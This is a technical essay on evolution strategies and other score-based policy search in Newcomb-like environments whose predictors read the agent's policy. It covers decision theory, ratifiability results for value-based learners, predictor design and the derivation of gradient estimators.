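# Evolution strategies and other zeroth-order policy search in environments that predict the policy

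## Newcomb's problem, policies and search by score

A policy gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. In machine learning it is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, the parameter vector θ. One way to improve a policy is to try complete parameter vectors, score each by the reward it produces, and move towards those with higher scores. Evolution strategies and other methods of this kind are called zeroth-order search because they use only these scores and no derivatives of the environment or the policy.

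Most theory about learning from reward assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. In a predictor environment, rewards or transitions also depend on the agent's policy, because something in the environment, such as a rival who has studied the agent or a program with access to its code, can predict that policy. When a method scores complete policies, each score includes the effect of the environment's reaction to the policy, so the method may settle on a policy that a method crediting single actions would abandon.

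The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

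| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers make more on average. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

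Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the payoff expected given that the agent performs it. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full, so an evidential agent one-boxes. Causal decision theory ranks each act by the payoff it would bring about, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. This includes the contents of the opaque box, so a causal agent two-boxes. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), the evidential agent picks the act *a* that maximises E(U | act = *a*), the conditional average of utility given that act. The causal agent maximises E(U(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention had set the act to *a*.

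Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one; among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured two and 21% favoured one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for two-boxing whenever the predictor works from statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation, so even causal reasoning favours one box. Such a predictor is science fiction for people but much less far-fetched for software, since Newcomb's problem is easy to build for agents whose source code one can copy, as Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision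 theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Much of the disagreement depends on when the participant chooses. Neal's statement of the problem gives participants ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. This timing is essential because earlier thinking could causally influence the prediction. Causal decision theorists can accept that it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reconciliation in which a rational person prepares for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational.

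A parameter search always fixes θ before the episode begins, and the prediction is part of the episode. If the predictor's forecast tracks the parameter vector being evaluated, changing θ causally affects what goes into the box. Even an engineer who is a convinced two-boxer should therefore pick one-boxing parameters for a robot that will meet the predictor next week. This follows from causal reasoning alone and involves no paradox.

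Oesterheld (2019) observes that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies rather than single actions, because the value of one action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Oesterheld adds that the best policy chosen in advance sometimes differs from the best action chosen on the spot. A commitment is a disposition to give something up when the moment comes, and it benefits the agent because others respond to the disposition. One-boxing is a small example, in which the agent gives up $1,000.

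### Environments that take the policy as an argument

Reinforcement learning normally models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) lets these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy. Its Newcomblike decision process has finite sets of states and actions, a discount factor, a transition function T(s, a, π) and a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state and π is the whole policy. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so the model specifies what an agent that always one-boxes would earn by two-boxing. The results below depend on this value.

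Their motivating case is an autonomous car. Suppose that each morning the car picks at random between careful and aggressive driving, and that other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they behave the same way around it on both kinds of day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better in the experiment. Now suppose a company deploys many such cars, all careful. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off and refusing them right of way. Trips become much longer than they were on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety gain disappears too. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully for a day while other drivers' beliefs about the car stayed fixed, so it could not measure the effect of a careful policy, which changes those beliefs. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human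 drivers bullying timid autonomous cars in this way.

Game theory could also model some of these situations, with the car company moving first and the drivers responding. The Newcomblike model is more general because it lets the environment react to the policy in any way, so the drivers need not be rational.

Newcomb's problem becomes a process with a single state. The policy one-boxes with probability q. The opaque box holds a prize B when it is full, and the other box always holds a smaller prize A. Bell and colleagues set B = 10 and A = 5, and their predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. One-boxing then pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 10q + 5, so the policy's average return is q(10q) + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q. This is its whole-policy score, the return a complete parameter vector earns when the environment responds to that vector.

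| q | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Whole-policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Along every row two-boxing is better by 5. Down the last column the score rises with q, and the best policy always one-boxes.

This predictor reads a probability, whereas in most philosophical versions the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy and can foresee any randomising the agent does. Bell and colleagues note that the philosophical version reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. They think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can draw pseudo-random numbers while anyone with its source code can still work out their distribution.

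### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state. This estimate is called the Q-value. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally tries others. It is an action-level learner, meaning that it assigns credit to single actions and treats the environment's response to the policy as fixed.

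Their main theorem uses an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem applies to any learner that in the limit takes only actions with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate for its policy whenever that policy converges. If such a learner converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy (in the states it keeps visiting). The common update rules Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA all satisfy the accuracy condition when the environment responds continuously to the policy, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates.

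The table shows why. Suppose a learner has settled on one-boxing. The box is nearly always full, so when the learner occasionally tries two-boxing, it gets 15 instead of 10. As its estimates come to reflect this, it shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the box less often and both payoffs fall, but two-boxing always returns 5 more than one-boxing. The only strongly ratifiable policy in this problem is to two-box every time, which earns 5, whereas one-boxing every time would earn 10.

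The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except in a small fraction of random trials, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge to any policy in this problem. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the policy. They also construct a three-action problem in which softmax learners, which choose actions with higher Q-values more often, almost surely fail to converge as their temperature is gradually lowered.

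The theorem also requires the learner to keep exploring. A learner that stops trying alternatives only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, meets this condition trivially. So a value-based learner that one-boxes may have stopped collecting the data that would have changed its policy.

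An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), seems at first to conflict with these findings. It ran SARSA on a robot version of Newcomb's problem and reported that SARSA learned the action with the highest expected utility, a result the paper contrasts with causal decision theory. The environment is the most likely explanation. If the prediction that fills the box matches the action taken with a fixed probability, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a value-based learner can easily learn that one-boxing gives more reward.

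### Doing what has paid

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and follows psychology's law of effect, repeating choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld shows that this agent ends up making the choices of evidential decision theory. The proof is trivial, as Oesterheld says, because the average payoff that has followed an act estimates the conditional expectation that an evidential agent maximises.

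But a Q-value is also a record of past reward, and Bell and colleagues' learners two-box. The two results are consistent because the action varied in one record and the policy varied in the other. Suppose a learner holds q at 0.9 for a thousand episodes. The predictor fills the box in about 900 of them, whichever action the learner draws, so its reward averages 9 after one-boxing and 14 after two-boxing. Choosing the action with the higher average therefore means two-boxing. Now suppose there are a thousand policies with different values of q, each with its own record. Those near q = 1 average about 10 and those near q = 0 about 5, so choosing a policy with a high average means choosing one that one-boxes.

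Philosophers call a version of this point the tickle defence. Once an agent knows the common cause of its choice and the prediction, the choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, so even an evidential agent should take both boxes. In Bell and colleagues' setting the common cause is the policy, so the choice of action gives no evidence about the prediction when the policy is held fixed, but it does when policies are compared.

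In their review of earlier work, Bell and colleagues make the same distinction between learners that assign values to actions and learners that assign values directly to policies. The latter tend to converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues analysed only simple value-based, model-free algorithms and left others, such as policy-gradient and model-based methods, to later work. They also suggested that an agent might learn to predict its return as a function of its policy, which would in principle avoid the failure, but they were unsure how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Zeroth-order search already evaluates policies directly, for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem.

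### Four ways to search by score

Evolution strategies start from a current parameter vector, the centre, and make N candidates by adding random Gaussian noise to it. The standard deviation σ of that noise is the noise scale, and N is the population size. In the version of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, each candidate plays a full episode, and the centre then moves by

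θ ← θ + (η / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in candidate i, Fᵢ is the return it earned and η is a step size. Noise that went with high returns counts for more. Salimans and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way on as many as 1,440 parallel workers, and the only result each worker had to report was a single number, the return of its episode.

Finite-difference methods estimate a slope by changing the parameters by a small known amount, often one parameter at a time, and dividing the change in score by the size of the step. Salimans and colleagues describe evolution strategies as finite differences taken in random directions.

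Genetic algorithms don't use gradients. They keep a population of parameter vectors, select the highest-scoring ones as parents, and fill the next generation with randomly altered copies of them. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Petroski Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) reports a simple genetic algorithm that evolved game-playing networks with over four million parameters.

Population-based training combines gradient learning with search by score. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), each member of a population learns by ordinary gradient steps. Occasionally, a member copies the weights and training settings of a better-scoring one, then perturbs the settings. Only the copying is search by score, and the learner inside each member may well be action-level.

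All four assign a complete parameter vector a single score that reflects everything that happened to it. If the predictor examined that vector and left the box empty, the score includes the effect of the empty box. None of the four separates the payoff of the action from the payoff of having been the sort of policy that takes it, and the score-based step cannot hold the predictor's response fixed.

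Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied these methods to large language models. They fine-tuned all of the models' billions of parameters using populations of only 30. On an arithmetic puzzle task, a three-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run. Each candidate always outputs the most probable next word, so it is a deterministic policy, and its q for a given prompt would be 0 or 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its reward depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate report on whether it knows the answer. Scoring the whole parameter vector captures that relation directly.

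However, a method can be called an evolution strategy without scoring candidates this way. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) perturbs parameters to get varied behaviour, but updates the model by raising the likelihood of the better outputs. That update uses derivatives of the policy and assigns credit to the text each candidate produced. If a one-boxing candidate found the box full, the reward would therefore affect the model only by making it more likely to write what that candidate wrote.

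## Finding out what the predictor reads, and when

A search learns by comparing candidates, so it can reward only those predictor responses that differ between them. If the opaque box is equally likely to be full for every candidate in a generation, the prize raises all their scores equally and does not affect which ones the search selects. Whether the search arrives at one-boxing therefore depends first on whose policy the predictor examined, and when.

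In Newcomb's problem this comes down to one number. The agent takes the opaque box whatever it does, so its average return is B times the chance that the box is full, plus A times the chance that it two-boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability that mixes the candidate's own q, with weight w, and some fixed policy's probability of one-boxing, r, with weight 1 − w. The candidate then scores

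B·(wq + (1 − w)r) + A·(1 − q)

As q rises, this score changes at a rate of Bw − A, which is positive only if w, the candidate's own share in the prediction, is greater than A/B. That threshold is one half with Bell and colleagues' prizes of 10 and 5, and one in a thousand with the original $1,000,000 and $1,000.

| What the predictor uses | Does its response change from candidate to candidate? | What the search selects |
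|---|---|---|
| The candidate's exact action probabilities | Yes | One-boxing |
| The candidate's weights or code | Yes, sometimes even when behaviour is the same | One-boxing, if the predictor reads them correctly |
| A simulated run of the candidate, without its random seed | Yes, on average over episodes | One-boxing |
| A simulated run of the candidate, with its random seed | Yes | One-boxing |
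| Past behaviour | Only as far as the record contains the candidate's own episodes | Depends on that share |
| The average behaviour of the population | No, all candidates meet the same response | Two-boxing, with one exception worked out below |
| The centre or the last deployed model | No | Two-boxing |
| A fixed label | No | Two-boxing |

### Predictors that examine the candidate

The most direct method is to give the environment the policy itself. In the Newcomb experiment of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the agent passes both its policy and the action it has drawn to the environment, and a perfect predictor predicts one-boxing at exactly the policy's rate. Each candidate gets its own prediction, and w is 1.

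Access to the probabilities is not always enough, because the predictor may respond to them coarsely. Neal imagines a group of people, half of whom take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart, and forecasts the likelier choice for each, is right 80% of the time. But anyone in the first half can work out that the box is full, whichever choice they end up drawing. A search can exploit such a predictor in the same way. If the box is full whenever q is at least 0.5, candidates at 0.85 and 0.95 both get a full box and score 10.75 and 10.25, so the search lowers q until some candidates fall below 0.5 and get an empty one.

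Nozick's rule for randomisers, which Neal regards as unmotivated, is that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. A neural network that outputs probabilities usually gives every action at least a tiny chance. Under a literal reading of the rule, every such candidate would find the box empty and the search would select two-boxing.

Predictors of software can often examine the weights or code directly. Everitt, Leike and Hutter point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) that a predictor barely better than chance can create a Newcomb-like problem if the stakes are high enough. A predictor that examines weights may respond to features that don't affect behaviour. Two candidates with the same q could then find different amounts in the boxes, and the search would favour the one whose weights looked more like a one-boxer's to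 the predictor.

A predictor can also run a copy of the candidate and watch what it does. The payoffs then depend on whether the copy shares the candidate's seed, the starting number that determines a program's sequence of pseudo-random numbers. For a policy with q = 0.5, a copy without the seed chooses independently of the candidate, so payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15 are equally common. If the copy has the seed, it always makes the same choice as the candidate, which therefore earns 10 when it one-boxes and 5 when it two-boxes.

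The average for any q is still 5 + 5q with or without seed access, so a zeroth-order search optimizes the same objective either way. Seed access makes the scores less noisy. At q = 0.5, it reduces the variance of a single episode's score from 31.25 to 6.25, so a fifth as many repeats give the same precision.

For an action-level learner, the outcome depends on whether the predictor has access to the seed. With access, two-boxing earns a reward 5 lower than one-boxing in the learner's records, instead of 5 higher, so the learner can learn to one-box. In Death in Damascus, seed access also changes the best policy. An agent that picks a city at random never escapes if Death has the seed, but escapes half the time otherwise.

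Running a policy to predict its action can change what it does next. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, describe a policy that draws from a pseudo-random generator each time it acts. Each query advances the generator, so a second query may return a different action even without training in between. Their remedy is to give each policy its own generator and advance it only when the policy is trained. In a search whose candidates don't train during an episode, the equivalent is to save the generator's state before the prediction and restore it afterwards.

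### Records and labels

A predictor that works from past behaviour responds to a candidate only once the candidate has a record. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability equal to the one-boxing rate over the last 100 episodes, and each new candidate starts with a record consisting of the centre's episodes. Over its first n episodes (up to 100), the candidate's average share of the record is (n − 1)/200, so a candidate scored on 20 episodes has w = 0.095. That is more than enough for one-boxing to score higher than two-boxing in the million-dollar problem, but far too little with prizes of 10 and 5, where the candidate would have to play more than 101 episodes. The same difficulty arises in environments that adapt gradually to a policy.

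Letting each candidate fill the record before scoring begins raises w to 1. The worst arrangement is a single record that successive candidates share. If each is scored on only a few episodes, most of the benefit of its one-boxing goes to later candidates. Context swapping moves learners between environments to separate them from their own influence.

The search cannot influence a prediction based only on a fixed label. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and the oracle leaves the opaque box empty because philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. A predictor of software could use the developer's name or the model family in the same way. Changing θ changes neither, so all candidates face the same opaque box and two-boxing scores higher by A.

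In the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues also discuss, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, which is enjoyable but is also evidence of infection. Evidential decision theory, as they present it, advises against petting. A parameter search would select petting, because changing θ has no effect on who is infected and petting raises a candidate's score. So zeroth-order search is not evidential in general. It agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem only when the parameters being scored affect the prediction.

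### When the predictor reads the centre

In an evolution strategy the centre is often the only parameter vector that anyone saves, because workers discard their candidates after scoring. A predictor that loads the latest saved file at the start of each generation therefore examines the centre, which is a policy that none of the candidates is following. The candidate's score becomes

B·q(centre) + A·(1 − q(candidate))

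The first term is the same for the whole generation. All the differences come from the second, which favours two-boxing.

Suppose the centre has q = 0.9 and two candidates have q = 0.85 and q = 0.95. If the predictor reads the centre, the box is full 90% of the time for both candidates, so they score 9.75 and 9.25, and the search moves towards 0.85. If the predictor had read the candidates, they would have scored 9.25 and 9.75, and the search would have moved towards 0.95.

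In each generation, the update moves the centre towards the higher scorers, and the predictor then loads the new centre and fills the box less often for everyone. As a result, the average score falls steadily from 9.5 towards 5. A decline like this, in a search that appears to be working normally, is a reason to check which parameters the predictor is loading.

The decline is easier to miss when the predictor studies the last deployed model. Suppose that model always one-boxes. The box stays full throughout the search, and scores climb from 10 to 15 as the candidates learn to two-box. Once the developer deploys the winner, the predictor studies it and the return falls to 5.

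### When the predictor reads the population's average

Now suppose the predictor responds to the average of the N candidates in the current generation, as road users might respond to a mixed fleet of cars that all look alike. Writing q̄ for the average of the candidates' probabilities of one-boxing, candidate i scores

Fᵢ = B·q̄ + A·(1 − qᵢ)

Each candidate's own probability has weight 1/N in the average q̄. The basic evolution-strategy update multiplies each candidate's score by that candidate's own noise. The other candidates' noise is independent of it, so their contributions average out to zero. The expected gradient per unit of q is therefore B/N − A.

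With prizes of 10 and 5, the gradient is zero for two candidates and negative for any larger population. With the original amounts, it is positive for any population under 1,000. For N = 30, it is about +32,333, which strongly favours one-boxing. This is the exception in the table above.

The exception disappears as soon as the search compares the candidates with one another. Subtracting the generation's mean score from each candidate's score leaves

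Fᵢ − F̄ = −A·(qᵢ − q̄)

and B has dropped out. The expected gradient is now −A(1 − 1/N), or about −967 for the same population of 30. A bookkeeping step that many implementations apply by default has reversed what the search selects.

Using ranks instead of scores has the same effect, because adding B·q̄ to every score leaves their order unchanged. Scoring candidates in mirrored pairs, one with noise +ε and the other with −ε, also has this effect if only the difference between the two scores is used. A candidate that one-boxes more often raises B·q̄ equally for all N candidates, so it gains no advantage over the others and gives up A.

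Using raw scores is a poor way to keep the B/N term, because the shared amount B·q̄ also multiplies the average of the noise vectors, which is rarely exactly zero. Suppose q equals a single parameter, with q = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and N = 30. The noise that the prize adds to one update is then about 27 times as large as the B/N term, and averaging it down to the same size would take about 750 generations. People subtract the mean score to remove this noise, but doing so also removes the B/N term.

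A better solution is to fill a separate population with copies of each candidate. The average the predictor uses for each population is then that candidate's q, so the response differs between candidates again. For Bell and colleagues' car company, this would mean giving each candidate a separate town.

### A library of environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready test bed in extended environments, which can simulate the agent and base rewards and observations on what it would do in other circumstances. Like Bell and colleagues' environments, they can depend on what the current policy would do in a different situation, but they can also depend on what the agent would do after a completely different history, including one it would never produce.

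Their Tempting Button environment clearly shows an incentive for commitment. The agent sees a button with 25% probability on each turn. Pushing it earns +1 and leaving it alone earns −1. When there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to test whether it would push a button if there were one, and the agent gets −1 if the copy would push and +1 if it would not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5, even though pushing earns 2 more than not pushing whenever a button appears.

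They ran four standard learners in it for 100,000 steps with five random seeds: a Q-learner, its neural-network counterpart DQN, and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO. All four lost points, and A2C scored almost exactly what constant pushing would have scored. The October 2021 version of the paper also reports scores over a library of 25 extended environments. Each environment was paired with an opposite that reversed the sign of its rewards, so an agent that ignored its surroundings would score 0.

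| Learner | Tempting Button | Whole library | Whole library, with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The whole-library scores are weak evidence of which learner is best. A trivial agent that takes the first action it has never been punished for scored 0.76, higher than all of the learners. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the environments. They also warn that the results depend on each method's default settings.

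The reality check in the last column modifies the agent so that, before acting, it checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. In real episodes the history is always its own, so it acts as the original agent would given the same experience. Its behaviour changes only in simulations that give it a history it would not have produced, but this raised PPO's score from 0.07 to 0.33. The change also helped DQN and PPO when Alexander and colleagues combined two of their environments with CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task.

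They prove a related point with a small example. One environment gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take action *a* after a history in which it had taken action *b*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes *a* gets 1. A second agent also takes *a* in every situation it can reach, but would take *b* after that unreachable history, so it gets 0. The two agents act identically, yet a search by score would favour the first, so it can select dispositions that never show up in behaviour.

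The October 2021 version also contains a Newcomb environment. It keeps one copy of the agent, fills the box according to the copy's choice, and then trains the copy on the same experience as the agent. Standard learners quickly learned to one-box in it, although Bell and colleagues' theorem suggests they would two-box. The difference is probably due to the predictor's access to the agent's random seed. Alexander and colleagues require agents to be semi-deterministic, so that two copies with identical training act identically within one run of the program, for instance by drawing from a shared list of random numbers. The copy therefore predicts even the agent's exploratory choices, and two-boxing always yields $1,000 while one-boxing always yields $1,000,000. Tempting Button stays hard for the same learners because the simulated choice affects turns on which the agent has no button to push.

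None of the agents they measured was a zeroth-order search. In Tempting Button, a policy that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p per turn, so a search that scored complete policies should learn to leave the button alone. The library builds its simulated copies by calling the agent's class, which normally returns an untrained agent. This works for a learner that starts untrained and trains alongside its copy. In an evolution strategy, however, θ determines each candidate's behaviour, so the class has to return a copy that already holds that candidate's θ. Otherwise the environment simulates an untrained network, or the centre, and responds the same way to every candidate.

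### A check before training

The check runs two fixed policies, one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, as candidates in the same generation. Both are loaded through the code that normally delivers perturbed parameters, all updates are switched off, and the predictions are recorded along with the returns. If the predictor reads candidates accurately, the box will always be full for the one-boxer and never for the two-boxer, and with prizes of 10 and 5 they will earn 10 and 5 respectively. If it reads a centre with q = 0.5, the box will be full half the time for both, and they will earn 5 and 10 on average.

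Running the two policies separately can give a false pass. If each is used as the centre in turn, or fills a whole population, the predictions will differ even if the predictor never responds to individual candidates. If the predictor reads the population average, changing the other candidates while keeping the two test policies in place will shift both predictions together. Scoring the two policies in the opposite order will reveal any record that carries over from one to the next.

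Two more runs are worthwhile. The first repeats the comparison with a pair of real candidates, which may differ by only a few hundredths in q. A predictor with a threshold can distinguish the two extremes and still make the same prediction for all the real candidates. The second run uses a policy with q = 0.5 to measure how often the prediction matches the action. A predictor without the seed will match about half the time, and one that simulates the policy with the seed will match every time.

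The number of episodes needed depends on the prizes. The difference between the two fixed policies' fill rates estimates w, and one-boxing earns more when w is above A/B. With prizes of 10 and 5, the threshold is 0.5, and a few dozen episodes will usually show whether w is above it. With $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the box is full about half the time, detecting a difference that small at two standard errors takes around two million episodes per policy, so a short test that finds no difference cannot rule out an incentive to one-box.

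## What evolution strategies and finite differences compute

In each generation, the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues makes N candidates by adding noise σεᵢ to the centre, scores each by its return Fᵢ over a full episode, and moves the centre by (η / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ. Only the scoring involves the environment, so the predictor can affect the update only through the returns, which include only reactions that happen before the episode ends. Salimans and colleagues capped the episode length, for example at twice the average number of steps, so that a few long episodes would not leave the other processors idle. If other drivers need 500 steps to notice that a car is timid and the cap is 400, the score leaves out their reaction.

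To save memory, Qiu and colleagues add the noise to a language model's weights in place, one layer at a time. After scoring, they regenerate the same noise from its random seed and subtract it. A predictor that inspects the weights after the subtraction reads the centre instead of the perturbed policy.

### The gradient of a smoothed return

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, explain why a score-weighted average of random noise points uphill. They treat candidates as draws from a probability distribution and try to raise the average return over that distribution. With Gaussian noise around θ, the average is

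J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] = ∫ F(z) p(z | θ) dz

where z is a candidate's parameter vector and p is the density of the Gaussian. J is a smoothed version of the return, because its value at θ averages F over the surrounding region.

In the integral, θ appears only in p. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so

∇J(θ) = E[F(z) ∇ log p(z | θ)]

For this Gaussian, log p(z | θ) is a constant minus |z − θ|²/2σ². Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

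∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The update rule uses the sample average of this expression, (1 / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, multiplied by the step size η.

The derivation never differentiates F, so the return can be discontinuous, and it can depend on a program, such as the predictor's, that nobody could write down as a formula.

The threshold predictor described earlier, which fills the box whenever a candidate's q is at least 0.5, illustrates the effect of smoothing. Without smoothing, the return is highest at q = 0.5, where the agent gets a full box and still takes the extra 5 half the time. If q itself is the parameter and σ = 0.1, the smoothed return is highest at about q = 0.70, because a centre any closer to the threshold would put too many candidates below it. An evolution strategy therefore settles near 0.70. A finite-difference search with a step of 0.01 measures a slope of −5 at that point and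 keeps lowering q until it reaches the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lehman and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. Lehman's group trained networks of nearly 167,000 parameters with each method, and the networks from the evolution strategy were more robust to perturbations of their parameters.

The smoothed objective came late in the history of these methods. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s as a procedure that scores a batch of vectors, keeps the best and mutates them. Wierstra and colleagues replaced the surviving population with a distribution with its own parameters. They adapted both its centre and its shape by following the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting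 it. When σ is fixed and the same in every direction, the natural gradient for the centre is σ² times the ordinary gradient, so both point the same way.

### One parameter at a time, or all at once

A central finite difference scores the policy with one parameter raised by a small amount c and again with it lowered by c, then divides the difference in return by 2c. So a network with a million parameters needs two million scores for one gradient.

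Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, needs two evaluations. It moves every parameter up or down by c, choosing each sign at random, and scores the result. It then scores the original parameters with every move reversed. To get the estimate for each parameter, it subtracts the second return from the first, divides by 2c, and multiplies by the sign of that parameter's first move.

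Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the return rises by 4 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. Changing one parameter at a time gives the gradient, (4, 1), after four scores. An SPSA pair that moves both parameters in the same direction gives a slope of 4 + 1 = 5 and an estimate of (5, 5). A pair that moves them in opposite directions gives a slope of 4 − 1 = 3 and an estimate of (3, −3). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (4, 1).

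An evolution strategy does the same with Gaussian noise in place of random signs, and Salimans and colleagues list SPSA among the other names for their estimator. They also score candidates in mirrored pairs. Since ε and −ε are equally likely, the gradient of the smoothed return can also take the form

∇J(θ) = (1/2σ) E[(F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)) ε]

The subtraction removes whatever the two candidates have in common, which is usually most of the return.

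In a predictor environment, all these methods estimate the same thing if the predictor examines every vector that the search scores. The predictor then makes a separate prediction for each of the two vectors in a one-parameter difference, just as it does for two candidates. The methods differ in how much each comparison changes the policy. Changing one weight among millions may change q too little for a real predictor to detect, but changing all of them can change q much more.

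Sampling random directions saves evaluations but makes the gradient estimate less accurate. If the return is roughly linear near the centre, the error of an estimate from P mirrored pairs in d dimensions is about √(d/P) times as long as the gradient. For a model with three billion parameters and 30 candidates, the error is about 10,000 times as long. Surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues still improved models of this size with populations of 30.

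The likely reason is that most directions in parameter space hardly affect the score. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose inputs are duplicated. This doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder, and the search behaves identically once the noise and step size are reduced to match. A predictor that reads the policy's weights could undo some of this advantage, because its predictions may change along directions that don't affect behaviour.

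Estimating gradients with less memory also doesn't guarantee good results. Qiu and colleagues report that MeZO, an earlier method by Malladi and colleagues that used SPSA to fine-tune language models, greatly reduced memory use but performed no better than other methods.

### The two parts of the gradient

In a problem with one decision, a policy's average return is

V = Σ π(a) r(a, π)

where π(a) is the probability of action a, and r(a, π) is the average reward for that action when the environment responds to π. The policy appears twice, so by the product rule the gradient has two parts:

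∇V = Σ ∇π(a) r(a, π) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a, π)

The first sum, the action part, measures the effect of changing the action probabilities while the environment stays fixed. The second sum, the response part, measures the effect of the environment's reaction to the new policy while the action probabilities stay fixed.

With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 10q + 5. Raising q shifts probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, so the action part is 10q − (10q + 5) = −5. Raising q also makes the box full more often, which raises each action's average reward by 10 per unit of q. The response part is therefore 10q + 10(1 − q) = +10. The total is +5, which is the slope of the return 5 + 5q.

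| Part of the gradient | Change in return per unit of q |
|---|---|
| Action part, with the predictor's response fixed | −5 |
| Response part, with the action probabilities fixed | +10 |
| Total | +5 |

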